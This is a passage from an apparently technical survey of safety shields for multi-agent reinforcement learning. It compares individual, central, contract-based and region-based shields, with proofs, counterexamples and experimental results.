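|---|---|---|---|
| ISR map, fixed start | 90.4 (0) | 89.9 (0) | 90.0 (12.3) |
| Pentagon map, random start | 88.4 (0) | 80.3 (0) | 89.1 (0.9) |
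| SUNY map, random start | 78.1 (0) | 73.1 (0) | 77.3 (0.4) |
| Particles, velocity visible, random start | 94.6 (0) | 94.6 (0) | 93.7 (2.8) |
| Particles, velocity hidden, random start | 70.8 (0) | 80.5 (0) | 33.2 (115.7) |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently performs better on the grids. On the Pentagon and SUNY maps with random starts, however, agents with individual shields scored lower than those with a central shield by more than twice the combined standard error. The particle agents with hidden velocity did better with individual shields. The same researchers suggest in later work that this may be because an individual shield always treats an action the same way for a given observation. Under a central shield, whether an agent may take an action can also depend on what the others choose, which makes learning harder.

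The experiments also show why a correcting shield has to stay on after training. On the ISR map with a fixed start, agents that trained with individual shields and then ran without them had 25.8 violations per 100 episodes, about twice as many as agents that never had a shield. The zeros in the table also depend on the model being correct, and Melcer and colleagues report that several early versions of their models had subtle but serious bugs.

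### Agents that see different things

The split above requires all agents to see the same label. If they see different things, even fixing one safe joint action per state can fail, because an agent may not know which state the system is in. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses this case. Its method again starts from a central shield and, for each state, chooses one mask per agent so that every combination of allowed actions is safe. After making an observation, an agent may take only the actions that its masks allow in every state where it could make that observation.

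This intersection can be empty if the choices for different states are incompatible. In the paper's example, two agents each choose a₀ or a₁. They must choose the same action in state s₀ and different actions in state s₁. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 cannot. If the designer fixes a₀ for agent 1 in both states, agent 2 needs a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, so no action is safe for it in both. If the designer instead fixes a₀ for agent 2, agent 1 can safely choose a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁. Both designs use maximal masks in each state, so the designer cannot identify the better one by looking at one state at a time.

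Trying all combinations takes too long, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues instead hand the choice to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. The constraints are:

- Each state gets exactly one of its maximal products of masks.
- If an action is missing from an agent's mask in some state, the agent may not take it after any observation possible in that state.
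- Every observation leaves the agent at least one action.

Any solution gives safe shields that never block. If there is no solution, shields with more memory may still exist. No algorithm can decide the general problem, so a method that always terminates must sometimes fail to find a shield that exists.

The solver found shields for a task in which agents must move at every step and can see only adjacent squares, unless they switch on a flashlight that then needs time to recharge. The 2022 method does not apply to this task, and choosing the masks without the solver left at least one observation with no allowed action. Memory made the solver's shields much more useful, because an agent that remembers seeing its teammate on the previous step can rule out some collisions after the light goes off. On a 6 × 6 grid where the flashlight took five steps to recharge, agents averaged −20.6 with shields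 that used only the current observation and 56.0 with shields that also used the previous step. Agents with a central shield averaged 81.6.

### Shields that track what is still possible

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent's shield a longer memory. The designer writes a shield process, a short program that says which set the next state must lie in and can loop or branch on the current state. Software compiles the process into a global machine that reads the full state and outputs one mask per agent. It chooses the masks so that every combination of actions they allow is a safe joint action, and so that they allow as many joint actions as possible.

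Each agent then gets a local machine that reads only the agent's own observations. The machine stores the set of global-machine states still possible given the observations so far, rather than the whole history. It allows only the actions that are in the agent's mask in every one of those states.

Memory matters most for what the paper calls blind agents, whose observations never change. A shield without memory would give a blind agent the same mask at every step, so it could not require the agent to move at one step and stop at a later one. In the paper's example, the designer's process lists three successive sets of states that take two blind agents to their targets. Under the local machines that Yang and Yoshida derive from it, agent 1 moves down twice and then stays, while agent 2 stays once and then moves right twice. Each mask allows only one action, so the agents are safe but have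 nothing left to learn.

For a single step, safety follows from the construction. The global machine's masks combine only into safe joint actions, and an agent's local mask contains only actions from its global mask if the agent still considers the global machine's true state possible. This argument does not cover runs in which the global machine has already failed because the system left the states that the process prescribes, since a failed state does not restrict the local mask as long as some other state is still possible. The construction also does not prevent blocking, since the intersection may be empty.

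Yang and Yoshida check each instance with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, but do not prove a general theorem about whole runs. PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability of a collision or an empty mask over all policies. For the blind agents, all these probabilities are 0. In a finite model, a highest probability of 0 means no run can reach the unsafe state, so the check gives an absolute guarantee for that instance.

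In larger tests, two or three agents moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% of runs with three ended in a collision. The least restrictive shield, which branches on what the agents jointly observe, eliminated collisions but sometimes left an agent with no action:

| Agents | How many cells away an agent can see | Runs with an empty mask | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
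|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0 | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A simpler process, which only requires the next state to be safe, never produced an empty mask in these tests. But its masks have to work from many possible states at once, so they often force agents to stay in place. Under this process, all agents reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs.

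## Shields that rely on each other's promises

Sometimes no local shield can exist if teammates may act without restriction, but one can exist once the designer takes the teammates' own shields into account. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each agent's promise is a safety property that its shield enforces, and the designer builds the other shields on the assumption that this promise holds. The designer then has to prove the promises, and those proofs may rely on further assumptions. If the assumptions are circular, every proof can be valid while the combination is unsafe.

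### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid circular dependencies by ordering the agents. Each agent i has a promise φᵢ. Together, the promises φ₁, …, φₙ must imply the global requirement, and they may be stricter than it. The shield of agent 1 must enforce φ₁ without assuming any other promise. The shield of each later agent i must enforce φᵢ and may assume the promises of the agents before it, φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁.

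To build shield i, the designer starts from the transition system of the whole team and removes every joint action that the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁ forbids. Agent i's small model then contains only the changes to its view that are still possible, and shield i must enforce φᵢ in that model, again using restricted projection. By Theorem 2 of the paper, if every agent has such a shield and the combination exists, the combination enforces all the promises, and therefore the global requirement.

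The proof adds the shields one at a time. Agent 1's shield keeps its promise whatever the other agents do. Now suppose that shields 1 to i − 1 together enforce the first i − 1 promises. They then form a shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁, so the most permissive shield for that property allows everything they allow. Every run that can occur under the actual shields can therefore also occur in the system for which the designer built shield i. Shield i keeps φᵢ in all runs of that system, so the first i shields together enforce the first i promises.

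Computing the most permissive shield in the theorem could take as much computation as building a central shield, but the designer can often avoid it. By the same argument, shield i is correct as long as its model includes every move that the earlier promises leave possible, even if it also includes others. In practice, the designer may only need to delete the one event that a promise rules out.

### The car platoon

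In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, only the rearmost car had a shield without assumptions, since a follower could run into any other car. Number the cars from back to front, and let car i promise to keep the required distance to car i + 1. The environment drives the front car. The shields then follow one by one:

1. Car 1 has no follower, so its shield needs no assumption.
2. Car 2 may assume that car 1 never hits it. This deletes the collision that caused the trouble, and what remains is the same problem that car 1 had.
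3. Car 3 may assume that car 2 never hits it, and so on up to the last controlled car.

The order of the promises matters. If they ran from front to back, the front controlled car would come first and would need a shield that assumes nothing about the car behind it, which it does not have.

Since every car faces the same problem, Brorholt and colleagues compute one shield and reuse it for all of them. They compare this with a central shield, which covers all cars together:

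| Shield | Cars | Distance limit | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 3 | 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% complete |
| Central | 3 | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| One per car | 3 | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| One per car | 10 | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

Because the ten cars share a single shield, adding an eleventh would not increase the 6.5 seconds.

The promises can also go beyond the global requirement. In the same paper's chemical plant example, no tank may overflow, but only units 9 and 10 must never run empty. Unit 9 depends on deliveries from other units, so the designer adds a promise that no unit will run empty. External providers supply units 1 to 3, so the shields for these units need no assumptions. The shields for units 4 and 5 assume that the promises for units 1 to 3 hold, and the shields for later units rely on earlier units in the same way. Two shields are enough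 for the whole plant, one for units with a single outgoing pipe and one for units with two, and computing them took less than a second. The added promises prohibit units 1 to 8 from running empty, although the global requirement would permit it.

The guarantee holds only while every agent uses its shield. If car 1 ran without one and hit car 2, car 2 could no longer keep its own promise, and the assumption that car 3's shield relies on would no longer hold.

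The promises also make learning easier. When no follower can hit a car, what the car observes depends only on the traffic ahead of it, so the cars can learn one after another, starting at the front. Brorholt and colleagues score each policy by the sum of the distances between cars over 100 seconds, so a lower score means a tighter platoon. Ten cars that learned in sequence scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. A single policy that controlled all the cars was barely better than random. The best run of MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm used here without a shield, scored 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

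### Two cars at a crossing

Without an order, the shields' assumptions may be supported only by each other. Suppose two cars arrive at a crossing. Each can go or wait, but they must never both go. The designer of each car's shield assumes that this requirement already holds.

Car 1's designer therefore deletes the joint action (go, go) from the model. In the remaining model, car 1 is safe whether it goes or waits, so its shield allows both actions. Car 2's designer does the same. The cars choose separately, both go, and they crash.

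Each shield is computed correctly for its model, and each assumption matches the guarantee claimed for the other shield. But each designer proved only that the cars never both go if they never both go. Abadi and Plotkin note in *A Logical View of Composition* that circular reasoning is unsound when the two guarantees are the same property. Abadi and Lamport (1995) point out in *Conjoining Specifications* that if a component may assume its own guarantee, the circular argument can establish any guarantee for any component.

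The ordered rule does not permit this argument, because car 1 may assume nothing. Car 1 can instead promise to wait, which it can do whatever car 2 does, and this promise alone implies the requirement. Car 2's shield may then allow car 2 to go or wait.

Agents can rely on each other without circular reasoning when each promise depends only on promises already established. In a rule from *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026), component 2 first guarantees a property A₁ without any assumption. Component 1 uses A₁ to guarantee A₂, and component 2 then uses A₂ to guarantee the final goal.

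### When circular promises are sound

Some systems have no suitable first agent. In a platoon on a ring road, for example, every car has a follower, and each car's shield can guarantee that the car will not hit the one ahead only if its own follower does not hit it.

The promises are still sound here. Suppose cars do collide, and consider the first step in which this happens. No car had been hit before then, so every car still controlled its speed, and every shield was working under the conditions its designer had assumed. Each shield allows only actions that keep its car clear of the car ahead, whatever that car does in the same step. So no car can cause the first collision, and there are no collisions at all. The argument requires that a hit from behind affects a car only from the next step on. It would fail if a follower could push a car into the one ahead within a single step.

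Abadi and Lamport state the general condition. Component i guarantees Mᵢ on the assumption Eᵢ, and the guarantee must last at least one step longer than the assumption:

for every n ≥ 0, if Eᵢ holds for the first n states, then Mᵢ holds for the first n + 1 states.

When the assumptions are safety properties and the system has no outside environment, their composition theorem essentially requires that the guarantees M₁, …, Mₙ together imply every assumption Eᵢ. The proof is by induction over time. No assumption can fail before the first state, so every guarantee holds in the first state. The guarantees imply the assumptions, so the assumptions hold in the first state too. Every guarantee therefore holds through the second state, and the same argument extends this to every later state.

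The shields at the crossing do not meet this condition. If the cars have not both gone at once in any of the first n states, car 1's shield would have to ensure that they do not both go in the next step. But it allows "go", and car 2 may go at the same moment, so the guarantee fails at the same step as the assumption instead of one step later. A shield that met the condition would have to make its car wait.

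The theorem also needs the assumptions to be safety properties. Abadi and Lamport show why with two processes that share the variables c and d, both initially 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the converse. Both variables do stay at 0, since neither process can be the first to change its variable. If "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1", each process still meets its conditional guarantee, because it would copy a 1 if the other variable ever became 1. But both variables remain 0 forever. The reasoning that worked for "always 0" fails here because it relies on a violation having a first moment, at which one process breaks its own guarantee, and a violation of "eventually 1" has no such moment.

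Circular reasoning is easier to justify when only one agent acts at a time. Abadi and Plotkin attribute every step to an agent and require that only agent i's steps can break Mᵢ. In their example, process 1 alone writes the integer x₁ and process 2 alone writes x₂, and each guarantees that its own number never decreases as long as the other's does not. If process 1 made the last step of the shortest run that breaks a guarantee, all guarantees held before that step. Process 1's assumption therefore held too, so process 1 would have kept its guarantee. The same argument applies to process 2, so no such run exists. "Never both go" does not meet the requirement, since either car's move can break it.

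Abadi and Lamport show that the guarantee only needs to last as long as the assumption if no single step can break both. When agents act simultaneously, as shielded agents usually do, the designer has to check that the guarantee lasts one step longer than the assumption.

### Certifying all promises at once

Adalat and colleagues avoid both the order and the search for a first agent by checking the promises together. They call a list of promises, one per agent, a contract. Each promise is a safety formula in LTL about facts that the designer has assigned to that agent, such as whether a door is open. The method certifies a contract as follows:

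1. Check that the promises together imply the global requirement.
2. Turn each promise into a monitor, a finite machine that reads the facts true in each state and enters a bad state once the promise is broken beyond repair.
3. Combine the model of the environment with all the monitors. A state of this product records the state of the environment and the state of every monitor.
4. Start with all product states. Keep a state only if no monitor is in a bad state and the agents have non-empty masks such that every combination of allowed actions leads only to states that are still in the set. Repeat until no more states drop out.
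5. Certify the contract if the initial state remains.

In each remaining state, the method then selects one suitable set of masks. If several qualify, the implementation selects the set that allows the most actions, counted over all agents.

The safety proof is another induction over time. The initial state is in the final set, and every combination of allowed actions keeps the system in that set. No state in the set has a bad monitor, so every promise holds throughout the run, and by step 1 the global requirement holds too. The proof does not assume any promise. An agent's mask can depend on what its teammates will refrain from doing, but step 4 chooses all the masks together and tests every combination of them.

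At the crossing, both cars could promise "we never both go", and this promise would pass step 1. Masks that allow both cars to go would fail step 4, because the joint action (go, go) sends the monitors into a bad state. The method could certify the contract only with masks that make at least one car wait.

### The two-agent example

Adalat and colleagues illustrate the method with the smallest case from the previous section, where only (1, 1) is unsafe, and give (1, 0) the highest team reward. The cautious masks allow only (0, 0), so they block this best action.

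Now let agent 2 promise always to choose 0, and let agent 1 promise nothing. This implies the global requirement, since (1, 1) requires agent 2 to choose 1. Agent 2's monitor enters its bad state as soon as agent 2 chooses 1, and the model has to record the last joint action so that the monitor can read it. Step 4 then compares the possible masks:

| Agent 1's mask | Agent 2's mask | Agent 2's monitor | Result |
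|---|---|---|---|
| {0} or {1} | {0} | stays good | allowed |
| {0, 1} | {0} | stays good | allowed, most actions |
| any | {1} or {0, 1} | can turn bad | rejected |

Every state where the monitor is still good has suitable masks, so the method removes only the states where the monitor is bad. The initial state remains, and the method certifies the contract. Agent 1 may choose 0 or 1, and agent 2 must choose 0, so the agents can play (1, 0) but never (1, 1).

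Agent 2 can keep its promise whatever agent 1 does, so the ordered rule would also accept this contract, without circular reasoning. For contracts like this one, the advantage of the 2026 method is that nobody has to find the order.

### From one contract to a library

Usually many contracts imply the same requirement, and they differ in how well the team can perform under them. Adalat and colleagues therefore search through combinations of short formulas before training and store every certified contract in a library. During training, the agents try the stored contracts for blocks of five or ten episodes each. A selection rule then favours the contracts with the highest recent team reward and, in most of the experiments, adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. Agents may change contracts only between episodes, and every episode must start in a state that the new contract's certificate covers.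 Under these conditions each episode is safe, whichever contract the rule picks.

A stricter contract can give better results than one with larger masks because it can spare the agents a coordination problem they would otherwise have to learn to solve. The selection rule therefore compares rewards instead of counting allowed actions. Adalat and colleagues prove that limiting the agents to the library's contracts does not lower the best reward they can safely achieve, provided at least one contract allows an optimal safe policy. They do not prove that the selection rule finds this contract or that the agents learn the policy.

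To act without communication, each agent must also be able to work out its own mask from its observations and the name of the current contract. The designer has to establish this separately, because the safety theorem only covers runs in which all agents act within the correct masks. This condition is weaker than the one in Melcer and colleagues' decentralization method, where every agent has to track the shield's complete internal state. Here an agent does not need to know its teammates' masks.

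### Six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six cooperative tasks with two or three agents that learn:

| Task | Requirement | Contracts checked | Certified | Ordinary shield per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | each controlled car keeps a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Connector | no agent blocks a route reserved for another | 4,097 | 81 | none |
| Flatland | no train ends up in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
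| Level-Based Foraging | no agent tries to lift food that is too heavy | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Pressure Plate | the runner can always get back through the doors | 2 | 1 | none |
| RWARE | no empty robot blocks one carrying a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | none |

The last column shows whether each agent can have a shield without promises. In the Connector task, for example, agents draw paths on a grid, and the owner of a reserved route cannot stop a teammate from entering it. In the RWARE warehouse, the blocking robot and the carrier must sometimes make matching moves in the same step, and no move by the blocking robot is safe against every move by the carrier.

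In the Pressure Plate task, a promise lets one agent's mask allow actions it would otherwise have to block. Two agents, the holders, stand on plates to keep two doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always be able to return through any door it has entered. The runner cannot ensure this alone, because a holder may step off its plate and close the door. For comparison, Adalat and colleagues gave the runner a mask that kept it out of the doors and the area behind them. In the certified contract, the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's mask can allow it to cross.

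Each agent learned for a million steps per run, with three runs per setting. In the three tasks where ordinary shields exist, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary shields, and their reward approached that of a shielded central controller. Safety rests on the certificates, because reward curves cannot establish it. The certificates are valid only if each simplified model used to compute them includes every successor that matters for the monitors and preserves every fact that the formulas mention.

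### What certification costs

The contracts added almost no training time. With the independent learning algorithm IPPO, runs took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours on average under contracts, depending on the task, and between 0.72 and 1.04 hours without any shield. These times exclude building the library, which is the step where certification happens.

Certification brings back the problem that component shields were meant to solve, because the product contains the whole state of the environment as well as every monitor. The search also repeats the computation for every candidate contract that implies the requirement. The Car Platoon task in these experiments had three cars with speeds from 0 to 2 and a maximum gap of 20, while the ordered rule handled ten cars with speeds from −10 to 20 and a maximum gap of 200. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the ordered rule can work on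 each agent's small model alone. It needs less computation for a system like the platoon, where an order exists and the promises are easy to guess.

Brorholt and colleagues write the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". Adalat and colleagues automate part of this work with a search, but it combines facts that the designer has already defined, such as "this car follows conservatively". The search also tries only short formulas and stops after a fixed number of contracts. On four of the six tasks, where the limit was 4,096 or 12,000, it checked one more contract than the limit, which suggests that it stopped before trying them all.

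If the search finds no contract, safe shields may still exist. The contract may need longer formulas, a different set of facts, or masks that depend on more than the product state. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several older proof rules, including circular ones, are sound but also cannot prove every true statement about a combined system. The statements they miss are typically claims that something eventually happens, but some of the rules may also miss safety properties.

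## Shields that each guard a region

Certifying all the guarantees together requires a model of the whole environment. A designer can keep the models smaller by building one shield for each region of the state space and switching shields when the agent crosses a border. Failures arise at the borders because one shield can allow a move whose consequences appear only in the next shield's model.

### Joining and leaving a shield

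ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a row of six cells as their example. Agents move left, move right or stay, and no two may collide. Shield 1 covers cells 1 to 3 and shield 2 covers cells 4 to 6. Each shield monitors whichever agents are in its cells, up to a maximum that the designer fixes in advance.

In every step, the algorithm goes through three phases:

1. It finds the shield responsible for each agent. If an agent's action would take it across a border, the algorithm turns the action into two requests, "leave" for the current shield and "join" for the other.
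2. Each shield checks the actions and requests it has received together, and replaces unsafe ones with a default action, here "stay".
3. The algorithm compares the two answers for each crossing agent. The agent crosses only if both shields accept, and otherwise it takes the default action.

Suppose a blue agent stays in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4 requests to move left. Shield 2 approves the request to leave, but shield 1 rejects the request to join, so the orange agent stays in cell 4. Because an agent can remain in a region after that region's shield approves its exit, the designer must compute shield 2 so that it keeps other agents out of cell 4 until the orange agent has left.

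The safety proof covers three cases. If no agent crosses a border, each shield's output is safe for the agents it monitors. If both shields accept a crossing, it is safe in both regions. If a crossing is refused, the agents are still safe because the first shield already accounts for a refusal.

The proof assumes that the whole system is safe if every region is safe, so each violation must be detectable by a single shield. The rule "no two agents in one cell" meets this condition, but "at least one empty cell between agents" does not, because agents in cells 3 and 4 break it while each shield monitors only one of them.

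The default action must also be safe at every border, however often a shield refuses. A fast car cannot stay where it is, and even a robot that can stop may be unable to wait indefinitely. Suppose the charger in cell 0 of the battery corridor is closed, and one region consists of cells 1 and 2. This region has no charger, so if the other shield may refuse forever, the battery eventually runs out. The region then has no winning state, although a robot with enough charge could safely cross to the charger in cell 4.

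In tests with two agents on four grid maps, each factored shield covered a block of 3 × 3 cells, and the trained agents never collided. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. In a separate navigation task with four agents, there were no collisions in 20,000 training episodes with factored shields and 14,419 without shields.

### Waiting at the border

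Factored shields can make agents slower. On one map, agents needed 14.0 steps on average, compared with 12.0 under a central shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute some of the slowdown to delays when agents switch shields.

In the row of six cells, suppose the blue agent tries to move right from cell 3 while the orange agent tries to follow from cell 2. A single shield for the whole row could let both move at once. With separate shields, shield 2 might not accept the blue agent, so shield 1 holds the orange agent back for a step.

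In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) remove such borders while the system runs. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach within k steps. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that covers them jointly, and it splits again when they move apart. On grid maps with four agents, the agents took fewer steps with this method than with factored shields. If all the agents gather, however, the merged shield becomes a central shield, with the same computational problem.

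Each of these shields also expires after at most k steps, and a new one replaces it. A k-step shield only ensures that the agents can stay safe until it expires, so it may expire in a doomed state. For example, with k = 2 and both chargers open, a corridor robot at (2, 3) may stay twice. It is then in the doomed state (2, 1), where the next shield has no safe action to offer. The paper's proof applies the argument for a central shield within each period of k steps, but it doesn't show that the next period starts in a winning state. This gap is harmless if the agents can stop safely from every safe state, as agents on a grid usually can.

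### Regions under partial observation

For a single agent that can see its state, dividing the map hardly reduces the computation, because the regions together have at least as many states as the map. Under partial observation, a shield has to work on belief supports, which are the sets of states the agent could be in. A model with 100 states can have up to about 10³⁰ belief supports, while four regions of 25 states have at most about 134 million in total.

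*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* divides the state space in this way. The submodel for a region contains the region's own states, called core states, and every outside state the system can reach from them in one step. These border states are absorbing, meaning every action leaves the system in the same state. A region's shield therefore checks the step across the border but not the steps after it.

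The paper calls a set of submodels an admissible composition if it meets two conditions:

- Every state of the system is a core state of at least one submodel.
- If the system can start in one of a region's core states, the region's submodel can start there too.

A submodel's unsafe states are the global unsafe states it contains, including those on its border. At runtime, the agent may take only actions allowed by the shields of all the regions it could be in.

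By Theorem 1 of the paper, if each shield prevents runs from reaching an unsafe state of its own submodel and the composition is admissible, the composed shield prevents runs from reaching any unsafe state of the whole system. The proof is by induction over the steps of a run. Every possible successor of an action belongs to at least one submodel, and an action that every shield allows has no unsafe successor in any submodel, so it cannot lead to an unsafe state.

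The paper compares the time to compute one shield for the whole system with the total time to compute the component shields. In the Obstacle(n) task, an agent crosses an n × n grid with traps and may slip one cell too far. In Refuel(n, E), a rover with a battery of capacity E must recharge on the way.

| Task | States, whole system | Time, one shield | States, submodel | Total time, component shields |
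|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | over 100,000 s | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel(10, 12) | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |

### A handover into a doomed state

Theorem 1 rules out unsafe runs, but it does not guarantee that the agent always has an allowed action. A four-state system, not taken from the paper, shows why this matters. The agent can see its current state.

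- Region 1 consists of the initial state s₀ and the state s₁. From s₀ the agent can go to s₁ or to t. In s₁ it can only stay, which is safe forever.
- Region 2 consists of t and the unsafe state u. Every action in t leads to u.

The composition is admissible, because the two regions cover all four states and region 1's submodel can start in s₀. In this submodel, t is an absorbing border state. Since t is not itself unsafe, the most permissive shield for region 1 allows the move to it:

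| State | Region 1's shield | Region 2's shield | Composed shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | go to s₁, go to t | not involved | go to s₁, go to t |
| s₁ | stay | not involved | stay |
| t | not involved | none | none |

The composed shield allows the agent to go from s₀ to t, where it allows no action. No allowed run contains u, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 is true, but for the run through t it is true only because no action remains. The physical system does not stop in t, and its next state is u whatever the agent does. A single shield for the whole system would have allowed only the move to s₁.

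Because the border state is absorbing, the problem does not appear in region 1's submodel. The paper computes the component shields with a method that Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) developed in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. They call a set of belief supports deadlock-free if each support in it has an action that is certain to lead to a support in the set, and they note that a deadlock-free winning region is enough for a pure safety requirement. In region 1's submodel, the set containing {s₀}, {s₁} and {t} is deadlock-free because the agent can stay in t forever. The set is not deadlock-free in the real system, and Theorem 1 has no condition that would rule this out.

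### Estimating how the agent arrives

If the system cannot start in a region, the paper also adds the region's precursor states, from which the system can enter the region, to the submodel and lets the submodel start in them. This over-approximates the belief supports with which the agent may arrive. In the example, the system cannot start in region 2, whose precursor is s₀.

The extra step requires region 2's shield to be correct at t. Without it, the composed shield can allow an unsafe run. Suppose region 2 also contains a safe state w where the agent can only stay, and the system can start in s₀ or w. The second admissibility condition then requires only that region 2's submodel can start in w. No run from w reaches t, so a shield that permits every action in region 2 has no unsafe run from w. Combined with region 1's shield, it allows the run from s₀ through t to u. The paper's proof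 does not cover this case because it applies each shield's guarantee to every belief support that arises, including those that the submodel cannot reach from its initial states. The extra step would not prevent this, since the paper describes it only for regions without an initial state.

In the original four-state example, the step could also prevent the blocking. Once region 2's submodel includes s₀, its shield can forbid the move from s₀ to t, leaving only the move to s₁. But this works only if the agent consults region 2's shield in s₀. In the paper's description of the running system, each shield receives only the possible states in its own part of the map. Region 2's shield then cannot forbid the move, and the agent still blocks at t.

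Consulting the shield early would give only one step of warning. Suppose region 1 has another state r between s₀ and t, and t is the only state that follows r. The precursor of region 2 is then r, and region 2's shield forbids the only action there, so the agent blocks at r instead of t. The submodels in the paper appear to overlap by a single move. A quadrant of Obstacle(20) has 100 cells, and an agent moves at most two cells at a time. Strips two cells wide along the quadrant's two inner sides add 40 cells, for a total of 140, close to the 145 states in the table.

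The paper reports no safety violations with component shields during or after learning, but this count does not show how often an agent had no allowed action. During learning, 75% of runs succeeded with component shields and 90% with a single shield. The paper explains that component shields do not lead the agent to its goal as easily, so the difference is not evidence that agents had no allowed action.

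### The entry condition

The missing condition concerns entry states, which are the states where an agent can arrive when it crosses a border with its shield's permission. Every entry state must lie in the receiving shield's winning region. A designer can enforce this with a computation that passes removals back across the borders:

1. Compute each region's winning region, treating a border state as harmless unless it is unsafe.
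2. Check whether each border state lies in the winning region of the region it belongs to. If it does not, treat it as unsafe in every submodel that has it on its border.
3. Recompute the affected winning regions and return to step 2, until step 2 finds no new border state to remove.

In the four-state example, t is not a winning state of region 2, so it is now unsafe in region 1's submodel. The shield for region 1 then allows only the move to s₁, and the computation stops.

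Removals can also travel back and forth. Take the battery corridor with cell 0 closed, and let region 1 contain cell 1 and the closed cell, while region 2 contains cells 2 to 4:

| Stage | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate computation | loses (1, 1) | loses (2, 1) |
| First exchange | loses (1, 2) | keeps its states, but no longer allows left at (2, 2) |
| Second exchange | no change | keeps its states, but no longer allows left at (2, 3) |

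Before the first exchange, region 1's shield allows the robot at (1, 2) to go right to (2, 1), where region 2's shield allows no action. After the exchange, (1, 2) is no longer a winning state, so region 2's shield must also block moves into it. The computation ends with the same 14 states as the repaired intersection of the battery and keep-out shields.

If the agent can see its state and the regions do not overlap, the computation always finds the winning region of the whole system. As with the repaired intersection, every remaining state has an action whose possible successors all remain, whichever region they are in, and the computation never removes a winning state. The composed shield is therefore also the most permissive one.

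Under partial observation, a belief support can contain states on both sides of a border, so checking border states one at a time is not enough. The shields on both sides must allow a common action, and every belief support that can follow must meet the same requirement. The earlier example of a robot that has one unit of battery left and may be in cell 1 or cell 3 shows how this can fail. Including these mixed belief supports in the computation reduces the savings from dividing the state space.

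The method of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues in effect checks the entry condition while the system runs, since a shield does not admit an agent it cannot keep safe. This removes the need for the exchanges in advance, but the method depends on the safe default action at every border.

### Working outwards from the goal

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) also pass winning regions between neighbours. Their robot moves through rooms without being sure of its position, and must reach a goal with probability 1 without ever entering an unsafe state. Each room's submodel includes the states just outside the room's doors as absorbing states.

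The algorithm first computes the winning region of the room that contains the goal. A state just outside a neighbouring room's door then counts as a goal for that room only if it lies in the winning region on the other side. Whenever a room gains new goals this way, the algorithm recomputes that room's winning region and queues its neighbours to be checked. It stops when the queue is empty. Sheng and colleagues prove that the rooms' winning regions together form a winning region for the whole system. The 2025 method, by contrast, lets a region treat border states as goals if the region beyond them connects to the goal's region, without checking that the next shield can keep the agent safe there.

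Building up from the goal can miss winning states. In the paper's example, three neighbouring cells A, B and C lie in a row from west to east, with A in one room and B and C in the next. A move covers one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. The robot can reach the goal safely from C. From B it cannot safely go east or south, but it can go back west. If a move east from A ends in B instead of C, the robot can return and try again, so by repeating this it reaches C with probability 1.

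A central shield allows this strategy, but the algorithm for separate rooms does not find it because it can add A only after B and B only after A. For a pure safety requirement, the exchange of removals avoids this problem. It begins with both states and removes a state only if every action there can lead to a removed or unsafe state, so two states that rely on each other can both remain.

Sheng and colleagues limited each shield computation to one hour. The computation of the central shield did not finish within the limit on three of their larger test problems, while the room-by-room computation finished even for a model with 1.2 million states. Their planner represents the belief by a sample of possible states. They acknowledge that one of their two ways of applying the shield can miss an unsafe state if the sample is too small, so the absolute guarantee requires exact belief supports.

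*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) states a similar condition for learned controllers that run one after another, for instance one per room of a labyrinth. Each controller has a set of entry states, where it may start, and a set of exit states, where it should finish. The controllers are composable if each controller's entry set contains either all or none of any other controller's exit states. The same controllers can then take over from any exit state a given controller reaches.

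The designer specifies each controller's entry and exit states in advance, and the guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the whole task succeeds. Each controller must reach its exit states with some minimum probability from every entry state. If failure were unavoidable from one of the entry states, this minimum would have to be 0, so the problem would be visible in the controller's own specification.

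## Continuous systems

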